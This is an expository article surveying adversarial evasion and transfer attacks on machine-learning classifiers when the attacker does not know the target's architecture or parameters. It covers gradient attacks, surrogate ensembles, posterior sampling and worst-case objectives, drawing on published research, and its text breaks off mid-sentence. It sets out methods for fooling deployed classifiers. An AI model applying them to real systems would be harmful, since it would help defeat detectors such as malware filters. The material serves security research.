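# Attacker uncertainty about the target model: attacks simulated over candidate architectures and parameter posteriors

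## What an attacker may not know about the target model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output for it. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) shows two pictures of a stop sign that look the same to a person, but the neural network under attack classifies the second as a yield sign. The researchers also attacked a network trained and hosted by MetaMind, an online service that did not disclose the network's parameters (the numbers, set during training, that determine what a network computes). They could send an input and get a label back. They used such labels to train their own network, altered inputs until that network misclassified them, and submitted the altered inputs to MetaMind's network, which misclassified 84.24% of them.

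Attackers outside the laboratory usually know a few things about the model they want to fool and have to guess the rest. They can express the guess as a probability distribution over the models that the target might be. Before interacting with the target, they can draw models from this distribution and look for an alteration that works on them. The attack's success depends on what the attacker doesn't know.

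An evasion attack changes the input at the time of use, without changing the model or its training data. The target model is the deployed model that the attacker wants to fool. A surrogate model is one that the attacker holds, can inspect, and attacks in place of the target. An adversarial example computed on the surrogate transfers if it also fools the target, and an attack that relies on this is called a transfer attack.

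The perturbation budget caps how far the attacker may move the input. For an original input $x$ with correct label $y$ and a change $\delta$, the cap is $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$ for some stated norm. For images, the norm is often $L_\infty$, the largest change to any single pixel value. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the target gets wrong. It rises with the budget, so a success rate means little without the budget. Much of the transfer literature allows 16/255, or 16 steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. Gubri (2023), in *What Matters in Model Training to Transfer Adversarial Examples*, objects that changes of this size can be visible, and also tests at 4/255. He counts only inputs that the target classified correctly before the attack, so the success rate excludes mistakes the model already made.

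### How a gradient attack works

Training and attacking use the same quantity. The loss $L(x, y, \theta)$ measures how bad the output of a model with parameters $\theta$ is on input $x$ when the correct label is $y$. For a classifier it is typically the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to $y$: zero when the model is certain and right, and ever larger as that probability falls. Training holds the data fixed and changes $\theta$ to make the loss small. An attack holds $\theta$ fixed and changes the input to make the loss large:

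$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y,\, \theta)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ lists, for every pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel's value rises. The fast gradient sign method computes it once and moves every pixel by the full budget, up or down, whichever raises the loss:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y, \theta)\big)$$

One gradient is only a local guide, because the loss curves as the image changes. The iterated version starts from $\delta_0 = 0$, takes small steps of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient at the altered image each time, and pulls the result back inside the budget whenever a step has left it:

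$$\delta_{i+1} = \mathrm{proj}_{\varepsilon}\Big(\delta_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x+\delta_i,\, y,\, \theta)\big)\Big)$$

After either version, the attacker clips pixel values to the legal range. Gubri found that the iterated version transfers better than both the single step and projected gradient descent, a variant that starts from random points inside the budget.

Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, trained a fairly simple network that correctly classified 99% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test set. A single-step attack cut its accuracy to 62%, and it classified one altered 2 as a 7, although the image still looks like a 2 to the eye. The attack requires precise knowledge of the architecture and the weights, and they call it debatable to assume an attacker has this in security settings. Every gradient above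 contains $\theta$, so an attacker without $\theta$ cannot compute it. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues instead propose adversarial risk analysis, a Bayesian method in which a defender models an opponent's decision problem without assuming common knowledge.

### The kinds of missing knowledge

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, a posted copy of work from 2013, drew up a list of what an attacker might know about a system. With the items that later authors added, it runs roughly as follows:

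- the architecture, meaning the type of model and, for a network, the number, kind and size of its layers;
- the trained parameters;
- the training data, or part of them;
- the input features, meaning the way in which an email or a PDF file becomes the numbers that the model takes in;
- the learning algorithm and its settings;
- any preprocessing of the input, and any defence around the model.

*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection, writes the attacker's knowledge as a triple of training data, feature space and classifier, $(\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f)$, and puts a hat on each component the attacker has to estimate. For example, $(\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{X}, \hat{f})$ describes an attacker who knows the features but has to collect her own data and train her own classifier.

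Access to the target's answers is separate from knowledge of its internals. Some services return a confidence score for every class, while others return only the winning label, which carries less information. Some attackers get no answer before the one attempt that counts. Gubri gives the example of an attack through a physical object, where each query requires printing the altered image, setting it up on site and digitising it again. Query-based attacks are impractical under those conditions because they generally need hundreds or thousands of answers, whereas a transfer attack needs none.

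Attackers are usually classified by how much they know about the target. A white-box attacker knows it fully, a black-box attacker knows at most its outputs, and a grey-box attacker is anywhere in between. White-box attacks are rarely realistic, but they give an upper bound on the damage, which one can compare with the damage weaker attackers do.

Definitions of a "graybox" attacker differ. *SoK* (2026), a survey of colluding attackers, uses the term only for someone who knows the architecture and the training configuration but not the parameters. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, also includes someone who has the training data. The US standards institute has a still broader definition, which includes an attacker who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data (NIST, 2025). For evasion, that last attacker hardly counts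 as graybox, because they can compute every gradient in the formulas above.

Readers cannot tell from the label "black-box" alone what the attacker knew or whether it could query the target. NIST describes black-box evasion as an attack by someone who can query the target, and treats transfer as a further method for restrictive settings. *SoK* puts attackers who cannot query in a separate category, "no access", which Gubri calls "NoBox". *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) calls its attack black-box, although the attacker knows both the architecture and the training set. The later thesis calls the same setting grey-box.

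### A threat model stated exactly

Gubri and colleagues do at least spell the setting out. A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and theirs makes five assumptions about the target:

1. The attacker knows its architecture, and so knows how it turns an input and a set of parameters into a prediction.
2. The attacker knows its training set.
3. The attacker does not know its parameters, which its owner found by ordinary maximum-likelihood training.
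4. The attacker knows a reasonable prior for those parameters.
5. The attacker gets no feedback from it.

The second assumption is generous to the attacker, because many owners of deployed models do not publish their training data. A result obtained under these five conditions may not hold for an attacker who has to find substitute data. The assumptions are useful because they isolate the effect of chance, which accounts for almost everything the attacker still doesn't know. Training starts from random parameter values, and each step uses a random batch of examples, so two runs of the same recipe end with different parameters. The attacker can therefore treat the target's parameters as random variables, even though their values are fixed.

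Bayesian statistics supplies the bookkeeping for this. A prior $p(\theta)$ assigns a plausibility to every possible setting of the parameters before one looks at the data. The likelihood $p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)$ is the probability of the training data $\mathcal{D}$ under a given setting. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the product so that the total is one:

$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(\mathcal{D})}$$

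The left-hand side is the posterior, which describes what it is reasonable to believe about $\theta$ after seeing the data. The fourth assumption comes down to one number in the standard case, the width of the prior. Most networks are trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, which amounts to a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. Its width depends on the strength of the penalty and the number of training examples.

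An attacker should consider the whole posterior, as an invented example shows. Suppose a two-class target has one of two parameter settings, A or B. The attacker initially finds them equally plausible, but the training data are four times as probable under A as under B, so the posterior probabilities are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. A perturbation tuned to A lowers the probability of the correct label to 0.1 under A but leaves it at 0.9 under B. The average is $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.26$, and the attack fails if the target uses B, which has probability 0.2. A second perturbation lowers the probability of the correct label to 0.2 under both settings. It is less effective than the first against A, but its average is lower and it fools the target under either setting.

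A real network can have millions of parameters, and nobody can add up over all their possible settings. Monte Carlo averaging replaces the full sum with a sample. The attacker draws $S$ settings $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_S$ from the posterior, computes the quantity of interest for each, and takes the mean. For the attack this gives

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} \hat{p}(y \mid x+\delta,\, \theta_s)$$

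where $\hat{p}(y \mid x+\delta, \theta_s)$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta_s$ gives to the correct label. If the draws are independent, the sampling error of the mean shrinks with the square root of $S$, so halving it takes four times as many models. The gradient methods carry over unchanged, since the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. A conventional transfer attack on one surrogate replaces the whole average with a single model. Training with weight decay looks for the peak of the posterior, and the attacker then proceeds as if the target sat exactly there.

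### From one guess to a distribution

NIST traces attacks on linear spam filters back to 2004 and credits two groups with independently developing gradient-based attacks in 2013. One of the groups, Biggio and colleagues, tested an attacker with limited knowledge from the start. They attacked malicious-PDF detectors that counted how often certain keywords occur in a file. Removing content tends to corrupt a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords, up to a limit of 50. When the attacker had full knowledge of a linear detector, 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough to evade it.

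The limited-knowledge attacker knew the features and the type of classifier, but had neither the trained detector nor its training data. She trained a surrogate on 100 other files, a fifth as many as in the original training set, using the labels that the detector gave them. Her attack was nearly as effective as it would have been with full knowledge, but her files came from the same population as the detector's training data, which made her task easier.

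Biggio and colleagues also noted that a surrogate is least reliable in regions without training data. They added a term to the attack that favours regions with many legitimate files, where the surrogate's estimate is more accurate. The term slowed attacks on linear detectors but was critical against neural networks, whose gradients were often close to zero. They suggested training several classifiers and averaging their outputs to estimate the target better.

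In the attack by Papernot and colleagues, the attacker needs only a handful of representative inputs, such as ten images of each digit, rather than a data set of her own. She picks an architecture that suits the task, asks the target to label the inputs, and trains a substitute on them. She then shifts each input in the direction that changes the substitute's output for the label the target assigned, asks for labels on the new points, and trains again. When the researchers queried with random noise instead, the substitute did not learn. With substitutes as simple as logistic regression, the method fooled models hosted by Amazon and Google on 96.19% and 88.94% of the adversarial examples, respectively. NIST classifies the method under score-based queries, but the paper assumes that the attacker sees only labels.

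In these 2016 experiments, the choice of layers in the substitute had relatively little effect on the attack's success, so not knowing the target's architecture did little to hinder the attacker. A companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), extended the method to other kinds of model and found that neural networks and logistic regression could serve as substitutes for every technique it studied except decision trees.

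These attackers still built their best guess at the target model and attacked that. By 2017 others were attacking several architectures at once, on the intuition that a perturbation that fools a diverse set of models is more likely to fool another. But diversity alone doesn't determine which models to include or how much weight to give each. Gubri and colleagues drew parameters in proportion to their posterior probability and, when the architecture was also unknown, weighted each candidate architecture by its own posterior probability.

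## Representing the attacker's uncertainty as a distribution over models

An attacker who knows neither the target's architecture nor its parameters has two things to guess. She starts from a candidate set $\mathcal{A}$, the architectures that she thinks the target might have. For each architecture $a$ in the set she works out a parameter posterior $p(\theta \mid a, \mathcal{D})$. She then averages over parameters within each architecture, and over architectures with weights $w_a$ that add up to one:

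$$p(y \mid x') = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} w_a \int \hat{p}_a(y \mid x', \theta)\, p(\theta \mid a, \mathcal{D})\, d\theta$$

Here $x'$ is the altered input, and $\hat{p}_a(y \mid x', \theta)$ is the probability that architecture $a$ with parameters $\theta$ gives to label $y$. Combining predictions this way is called model averaging. To simulate one target, the attacker draws an architecture with probability $w_a$, then draws parameters from that architecture's posterior. Suppose the attacker gives weight 0.7 to a residual network and 0.3 to a transformer, and a perturbation lowers the average probability of the correct label to 0.2 for the residual network and 0.6 for the transformer. The overall average is $0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.32$.

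Gubri and colleagues use this formula, as do Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, but the two papers use different weights. If the candidate set is too large to go through, Gubri and colleagues draw as many architectures from it as the computing budget allows. Arce and colleagues note that an integral can replace the sum to cover infinitely many candidates.

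### Which weights are right

Gubri and colleagues weight each architecture by its posterior probability:

$$w_a = p(a \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D} \mid a)\, p(a)$$

Here $p(a)$ is the prior probability of the architecture. The evidence, $p(\mathcal{D} \mid a)$, is the probability that the architecture assigns to the training data when its parameters are drawn from their prior. It is high if a large share of the architecture's plausible parameter settings explain the data well. Arce and colleagues leave the evidence out. Their attacker weights candidate models $\mathcal{M}_1, \dots, \mathcal{M}_K$ by her prior beliefs $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$.

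For an attacker, Arce and colleagues have the better formula. Evidence measures how well an architecture accounts for the labels in a data set. The attacker wants to know something else, namely which architecture a developer put into service. Write $T$ for the target's architecture. Bayes' rule then gives

$$p(T = a \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D} \mid T = a)\, p(T = a)$$

This looks like the formula of Gubri and colleagues, but here $p(\mathcal{D} \mid T = a)$ is the probability that this data set would exist given that the developer deployed $a$, not the evidence. If people collected and labelled the data without regard to the architecture later trained on them, this factor is the same for every $a$ and cancels, leaving only the prior.

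The attacker can learn something about the architecture from the data if the developer looked at them before choosing. If the developer trained several architectures and kept the one that did best on a validation set, the attacker should model that choice, including other factors such as running costs, speed, licences and habit. Evidence is a badly scaled proxy for the accuracy part. Architectures that explain the data well will often also predict well, but evidence multiplies over the training examples, so tiny differences become enormous. Suppose developers use two architectures equally often, and one gives each label a log-probability that is higher by 0.001 on average. With 50,000 training images, its evidence is larger by a factor of $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. If she weighted architectures by evidence, the attacker would put practically all her weight on that one, although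 the chance that the target has it is one half.

Gubri and colleagues don't settle the matter with their experiments, because they assume that all their candidate architectures have about equal evidence. They call this a strong assumption, but defend it by noting that the candidates are widely used and suit the benchmarks. Under this assumption the evidence cancels, and their weights become those of Arce and colleagues. To be fair to the ensemble attacks they compare against, they also exclude the target's architecture from the surrogate set, so it has weight zero in these tests. One of their arguments for preferring Bayesian averaging to a plain ensemble is that the true model lies within the attacker's hypotheses, and they quote the view that ensembles can be expected to do better when it doesn't. This argument works when the attacker knows the target's architecture, but not in tests that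 exclude it.

The same objection applies less to the parameter posterior, because a developer's training run does turn the data into parameters. Gubri and colleagues cite earlier work that found a strong correlation between how often ordinary training arrives at a given function and that function's posterior probability, so the posterior is a reasonable approximation to the spread of training outcomes. For both architectures and parameters, a model's weight should be the probability that the developer ends up with that model. A likelihood factor for architectures becomes appropriate once the attacker has data produced by the target, and Arce and colleagues mention that their attacker could refine her beliefs from the target's outputs.

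The integral also means something different in the two papers. Arce and colleagues attack a Bayesian model, which keeps a distribution over its parameters and returns the averaged prediction. Gubri and colleagues attack a conventional network with one fixed parameter setting that the attacker doesn't know. In the earlier example of a two-class target with two possible parameter settings, the perturbation tuned to the likelier setting lowered the average probability of the correct label to 0.26. A Bayesian target outputs that average, so the attack is certain to work. A conventional target has only one of the two settings, and the attack works with probability 0.8.

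### What to optimise

A distribution over models does not yet determine an attack. Write $m$ for a complete model (an architecture with its parameters), $p(m)$ for the attacker's belief that it is the target, and $\hat{p}_m(\delta)$ for the probability it gives to the correct class after the perturbation $\delta$. Let $s_m(\delta)$ be 1 if $\delta$ fools $m$ and 0 otherwise. Within the perturbation budget, the attacker could

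- attack the best guess, which means minimising $\hat{p}_{m^*}(\delta)$ for the single most probable model $m^*$;
- minimise the average probability of the correct class, $\sum_m p(m)\, \hat{p}_m(\delta)$;
- maximise the probability of success, $\sum_m p(m)\, s_m(\delta)$;
- maximise success on the worst candidate, $\min_m s_m(\delta)$.

If the attacker has one attempt and cares only about whether the target errs, the probability of success is by definition her objective. It is hard to optimise by gradient because $s_m$ jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary and is flat everywhere else, whereas the average probability is smooth.

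An invented example with three linear models shows how much the choice can matter. The input is the point $(0.6, 0.6)$, and the attacker may move it by at most 1 in $L_2$ (straight-line) distance. The candidate models have scores $A = x_1$, $B = x_2$ and $C = 1.2 - x_1$, and a step fools a model if it takes that model's score below 0. All three scores start at 0.6, so the attacker must move $x_1$ down by more than 0.6 to fool A, $x_2$ down by more than 0.6 to fool B, and $x_1$ *up* by more than 0.6 to fool C. No step can move $x_1$ both down and up, so no step fools all three models.

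Suppose the attacker assigns probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to A, B and C. If she attacks A alone, she uses her whole budget on $x_1$ and succeeds with probability 0.5. A diagonal step of about $(-0.71, -0.71)$ takes both coordinates just below zero. This fools A and B, so it succeeds with probability 0.8. She can't do better without fooling all three.

In this case, following the average score would also have led her to the diagonal, but only by coincidence. The average is $0.5x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.2(1.2 - x_1) = 0.3x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.24$, which falls fastest along the diagonal. With beliefs 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the average is $0.4x_1 + 0.2x_2 + 0.24$, and it falls fastest in the direction of about $(-0.89, -0.45)$. That step takes A's score to $-0.29$, well past its boundary, but leaves B's at $0.15$, so it succeeds with probability 0.6, while the diagonal would still succeed with probability 0.8.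 The step does give a lower average score than the diagonal, 0.15 against 0.18, but only because it pushes A further past its boundary, which doesn't make the attack more likely to succeed.

Averaging probabilities gives a result between those of averaging scores and maximising success, depending on how confident the models are. Suppose each model converts its score $s$ into a probability for the correct class with the logistic curve $1/(1 + e^{-ks})$, where a larger $k$ makes the curve steeper. With beliefs 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and $k = 1$, the step that minimises the average probability is about $(-0.92, -0.39)$, which fools only A. With $k = 20$ it is about $(-0.74, -0.67)$, which fools A and B. A model with a steep curve nearly always gives the correct class a probability near 0 or 1, so the average over such models is close to the probability that the attack fails.

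Gubri and colleagues state their objective as the average probability but, like most people in the field, replace it with a loss and average the gradients across architectures. With the usual logarithmic loss, the objective is even further from the probability of success. It improves as much when the attacker lowers an already fooled model's probability for the correct class from 0.01 to 0.001 as when the attacker lowers another model's from 0.5 to 0.05, although the first change does not affect the outcome.

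Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, give two reasons why attacks on an average of linear classifiers go wrong. A model that the perturbation already fools keeps contributing to the gradient, as model A did in the example. The attacker can also fool the average by fooling only some of the models, if the margin is large enough to outweigh the rest. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) gives a more extreme example in its appendix, with two linear classifiers whose average an attacker can fool more often than she can fool either of them. If she tested perturbations on that average as her surrogate, she would overestimate her chances against both possible targets.

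Perdomo and Singer's remedy is a loss that drops to zero as soon as a model is wrong, so that models already fooled no longer affect the gradient. They sum these losses, weighted by the attacker's beliefs, and prove that for binary linear classifiers, gradient descent on the sum finds the best perturbation whenever some perturbation within the budget fools every model. If no such perturbation exists, there is no guarantee. In the three-model example with beliefs 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the sum is smallest at $x_1 = 0$, on A's boundary, because once A's loss reaches zero, descent on C's loss moves $x_1$ back up.

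Maximising the probability of success exactly is hard in general. With $n$ classifiers and $k$ labels there are $k^n$ combinations of answers, each with its own region of the input space. For five networks with 1,000 labels, that is $10^{15}$ regions. Perdomo and Singer show that for linear classifiers the problem is tractable if the number of models is fixed. If that number can grow, finding a perturbation that reaches a given success probability is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to choose numbers from a list that add up to a given total. Each number becomes the belief in one classifier, and choosing numbers becomes choosing which classifiers to fool.

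### The worst candidate

An attacker may not trust her beliefs enough to act on them. In the three-model example, any single step fails to fool at least one model, so its worst-case success rate is 0. She can raise this to one half by choosing between $(-0.71, -0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$ with a fair coin, which fools B every time and A and C half the time each. No attack can guarantee more, because no step fools both A and C, so her success rates on the two add up to at most 1. If her beliefs are right, though, randomizing lowers her chance of success. With beliefs 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in A, B and C, the coin toss succeeds with probability $0.25 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.65$, compared with 0.8 for the best single step.

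Perdomo and Singer define the optimal attack on a set of classifiers in this way. Their attacker chooses a distribution $q$ over perturbations $v$:

$$\max_{q}\; \min_{c \in \mathcal{C}}\; \mathbb{E}_{v \sim q}\big[\ell_{0\text{-}1}(c,\, x+v,\, y)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of classifiers, and the loss $\ell_{0\text{-}1}$ is 1 if classifier $c$ misclassifies the altered input and 0 otherwise. The problem can be treated as a game between the attacker and an opponent who picks the classifier. The opponent's best strategy is a probability distribution over models, which is also the most pessimistic belief the attacker could hold. In the example, it assigns probability 0.5 to each of A and C. Under that belief, no attack succeeds with probability above 0.5, which is the probability the coin toss guarantees.

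Their algorithm finds the worst-case attack by repeatedly maximising the probability of success under different hypothetical beliefs about the target model. It starts with equal weights on all models and computes the best perturbation for those weights. Then it lowers the weight of each model that the perturbation fooled, so that the models that resisted count for more, and computes the best perturbation again. After a number of rounds (30 in their experiments), the attacker picks at random among all the perturbations found.

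The experiments used two sets of five models. One set contained linear classifiers for the digits 0, 1 and 2, each restricted to a random quarter of the pixels. The other contained publicly available networks with different architectures, trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. Each experiment used 100 images that all five models classified correctly. The table converts the reported accuracies to attack success rates. "Random model" means a model drawn with equal probability from the five, and "hardest model" means the one most resistant to the attack on a given image.

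| Attack | Linear, random model | Linear, hardest model | Networks, random model | Networks, hardest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best attack on a single model | 20% | 0% | 29.8% | 1% |
| Attack on the averaged model | 68.6% | 45% | 73.8% | 45% |
| Maximum success under equal beliefs | 88% | 70% | 83.8% | 64% |
| Worst candidate, randomised | 86.6% | 83.2% | 84.9% | 75.8% |

The linear models provide a cleaner test because the researchers could compute each attack on them exactly. Maximising the probability of success beats attacking the average by almost 20 points on a random model. Compared with maximising the probability of success, the worst-case attack does 1.4 points worse on a random model but 13.2 points better on the hardest one. However, the researchers deliberately made these models different by hiding most of the pixels from each. The choice of objective should matter less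 when the candidates are more alike.

With the neural networks, the attack on the average also used a different optimisation method, so the objective explains only part of its deficit. In the last two rows, the worst-case attack does about one point better on a random model than the attack under equal beliefs, which would be impossible if the latter had reached its true maximum. Gradient descent must have missed that maximum, and the extra rounds made up for some of the shortfall. All of these results are for attackers who have the five models themselves. Perdomo and Singer state this and distinguish their problem from an attack on a single unknown classifier.

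Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, extend the worst case from a short list to a whole class $\mathcal{F}$ of models, for example every network with a certain architecture. They train two networks against each other. A generator $g$ learns to alter inputs within the budget, with the help of some random noise $z$, while a classifier from the class learns to label the altered inputs correctly:

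$$\max_{g}\; \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\, z}\big[\ell(f(g(x,y,z)),\, y)\big]$$

At equilibrium, the generator's inputs are as hard as possible for the best classifier in the class $\mathcal{F}$, so every other member has at least as high an expected loss. The attacker plans for the best classifier because the target could be that one.

The proof that such an equilibrium exists requires a convex loss, a convex class of classifiers and a generator of unlimited capacity. A class is convex if a mixture of any two of its classifiers is also in it. Linear classifiers on fixed features meet this condition. If the features are the inputs, the optimal attack shifts all inputs with one label by the same amount towards those with the other label. Networks of a fixed architecture do not meet the condition. Bose and colleagues argue that they come close, but do not give a proof for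 networks.

In the experiment that best fits the theory, the attacker knows the architecture and has data similar to the target's training set, but not the set itself. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures, the generator fooled 87.0% of targets on average, compared with 84.0% for the best rival method. On MNIST the two tied at 89.5%. The largest gains came when the target had a different architecture from the classifier used in training, a case where the theorem gives no guarantee. A generator trained against a VGG-16 network raised the error rate of DenseNet-121 networks to 94.1%, compared with 64.1% for the best rival. So the worst-case theory can't fully explain why the method works.

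This approach also relies on beliefs about the developer. Bose and colleagues use prior knowledge to narrow the class of models, in the extreme case to the target alone. They also add a term that rewards the classifier for performing well on unaltered data, and report that they need it for their most effective attacks. Without it, the generator trains against classifiers that nobody would deploy, such as a network that withstands attacks but classifies unaltered data poorly. These methods express prior beliefs more crudely than a distribution would, because they exclude or penalise models instead of giving each one a weight. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Gallego Alcalá, 2021) argues that game-theoretic approaches assume common knowledge that real security settings lack, which is an objection to using equilibria to predict behaviour. An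 attacker can still use the worst case as a precaution, without supposing that anyone is playing against her.

### The value of knowing the target

In the three-model example, an attacker who knew the target would always succeed, since each model on its own is easy to fool. Without that knowledge, her best probability of success is 0.8 under either set of beliefs. The difference of 0.2 is the value of knowing the target.

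This value can never be negative. Let $u(\delta, m)$ be what the attacker gets from perturbation $\delta$ if the target is $m$, for instance 1 for success and 0 for failure. Take any perturbation $\delta'$ that she might choose without knowing the target. For every model $m$,

$$u(\delta', m) \le \max_{\delta} u(\delta, m)$$

because $\delta'$ is one of the perturbations over which the maximum runs. The inequality survives averaging over $m$. As it holds for every $\delta'$, it also holds for the best one:

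$$\max_{\delta'} \mathbb{E}_m\big[u(\delta', m)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_m\Big[\max_{\delta} u(\delta, m)\Big]$$

On the left, the attacker chooses a perturbation before she learns which model is the target, and on the right she chooses it afterward. The two sides are equal only if some single perturbation is optimal against every model she considers possible. In that case, knowing the target doesn't help her, and keeping the model secret doesn't protect its owner.

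Bose and colleagues show a matching result for the worst-case attacker. For a given set of altered inputs, the lowest loss that any classifier in the class can achieve never rises when the class gets larger, so an attacker who can rule out fewer classifiers cannot guarantee a higher loss.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) works through a small case of the same gap from the defender's side. Half of all inputs lie at 0 and have the label $-1$. The rest lie at $-1$ or $1$ and have the label $+1$. One classifier outputs $+1$ only to the left of $-\frac{1}{2}$, the other only to the right of $\frac{1}{2}$. An attacker who can move inputs by one unit and knows which classifier is running can make it wrong every time. Suppose instead that the defender chooses between the two by a coin toss the attacker can't see. The attacker can still move the inputs at $-1$ and $1$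 to 0, where both classifiers are wrong, but moving an input from 0 to either side fools only one of them. The error rate is then 3/4, so knowing which classifier is running raises the attacker's success rate by 1/4.

A random mixture of classifiers isn't always harder to attack than the classifiers it draws on. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* gives conditions under which it is, and *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* looks for such conditions when there are more than two classes. Randomising also differs from an attacker's ignorance of a fixed target when the attacker can try more than once. If the target is fixed and moving left failed, she knows to move right, but if the defender draws a new classifier at random for each attempt, she learns nothing from the failure about which move will work next.

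The two levels of the mixture formula divide the gap into two parts. Suppose the attacker learns the architecture $a$ but not the parameters. Her expected result then lies between the extremes:

$$\max_{\delta} \mathbb{E}_{a,\theta}\big[u\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_a\Big[\max_{\delta} \mathbb{E}_{\theta \mid a}\big[u\big]\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{a,\theta}\Big[\max_{\delta} u\Big]$$

The first step up is the value of knowing the architecture, and the second is the further value of knowing the parameters. Either can be zero, because information has value only if it would change the attack. In the earlier example, the attacker's beliefs in models A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If she learns whether the target is C, she can attack C when it is and use the diagonal, which fools both A and B, when it isn't. She then always succeeds, so the answer raises her probability of success from 0.8 to 1.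 Learning whether the target is B has no value. She succeeds if it is B, which has probability 0.3, and otherwise she has to choose between A and C and does best with A. Her total probability of success is $0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8$, the same as without the answer.

The figure of 0.2 is wrong if the attacker's beliefs are wrong, but knowledge can't hurt her whatever she believes, because the first inequality holds for each model separately. This guarantee assumes that she finds the best perturbation each time, which real attacks only approximate. Arce and colleagues report a case, at small perturbation sizes, in which an attacker who knew only some of the input features did better than one with full knowledge.

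## Known architecture, unknown parameters: sampling from a posterior

An attacker who knows the target's architecture and training data and lacks only the parameters needs the probability that the developer's training run ended at any given parameter setting. The training distribution, $q(\theta)$, gives this probability. It is the distribution of parameters that the developer's recipe would produce over many runs with different random seeds. It differs from the posterior $p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})$, which depends on the prior and the data but not on the optimiser, the learning rate or when the developer stopped training.

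Logistic regression with weight decay shows how much $q$ can differ from the posterior. The penalised loss has a single minimum, and every training run that converges reaches it, whatever the seed. An attacker who has the data and knows the strength of the penalty can repeat the training and get the target's exact parameters, so $q$ puts all its probability on one setting. The posterior still has some width because the data don't rule out nearby settings. If she attacked posterior samples, she would hedge against targets that can't occur.

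A neural network's loss has many low points, and the random seed determines which one a training run reaches. The posterior probability of a low region depends on how well its parameters explain the data and on its prior probability, and it can differ from the fraction of training runs that end there. Suppose a wide region holds 0.9 of the posterior and a narrow one holds 0.1, but half of all runs end in the narrow one. An attacker sampling from the posterior would estimate a 90% chance of success for a perturbation that works only in the wide region, but it would succeed half the time.

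An attack depends only on a network's outputs, so it is enough for posterior samples to behave like trained networks on and around the attacked input, even if the two distributions over parameters differ. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes many parameters but leaves the outputs the same.

### The argument for using the posterior

Gubri and colleagues justify attacking posterior samples in four steps:

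1. Training is random, so an attacker who knows everything except the parameters should treat them as a draw from $q$.
2. The training distribution $q$ is approximately the posterior.
3. The best transferable perturbation is therefore approximately the one that gives the correct label the lowest average probability under the posterior.
4. The attacker can estimate that average from a limited number of posterior samples.

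Treating the parameters as random is largely uncontroversial. But $q$ depends on the optimiser and the learning-rate schedule, and the threat model doesn't include either in what the attacker knows. She can compute the posterior without them only because it doesn't account for them.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that training outcomes follow the posterior, for which Gubri and colleagues cite two works. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) showed that stochastic gradient descent with a constant learning rate keeps moving around a low point of the loss, and that the distribution of its positions approximates a posterior. However, developers usually lower the learning rate in steps, which damps this movement, so a finished network should lie closer to the low point than the constant-rate result suggests. The result also covers only one low point, so the attacker can't use it to estimate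 how often training runs reach each of the others. Gubri and colleagues address this by averaging over low points, but they give no separate argument that the averaged distribution has the right weights.

Mingard and colleagues (2020), who found the strong correlation mentioned earlier, provide more relevant evidence because they compared functions rather than parameters. But even with a strong correlation, how often training finds a function can differ considerably from the function's posterior probability. The title of their paper describes gradient descent as "almost" a Bayesian sampler. Gubri and colleagues list their own reliance on this finding as a threat to the validity of their study.

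### How to draw the samples

An attacker can avoid using the posterior by training a deep ensemble, which consists of several networks of one architecture trained independently, each with its own random start and batch order. If she uses the developer's recipe, these networks are exact draws from $q$. Gubri and colleagues accept this, and call the deep ensemble optimal for a known architecture if computing power is unlimited and the attack finds its minimum. They recommend posterior sampling because it takes less computation than a deep ensemble, where each additional network requires a full training run.

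Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is at the other extreme. Specialists regard it as the gold standard for posterior sampling. Its samples become exact if it runs long enough, but it is so slow that Gubri and colleagues could use it only for a small network on MNIST.

Their main method is cyclical stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (cSGLD). Langevin dynamics is gradient ascent on the log-posterior with added noise:

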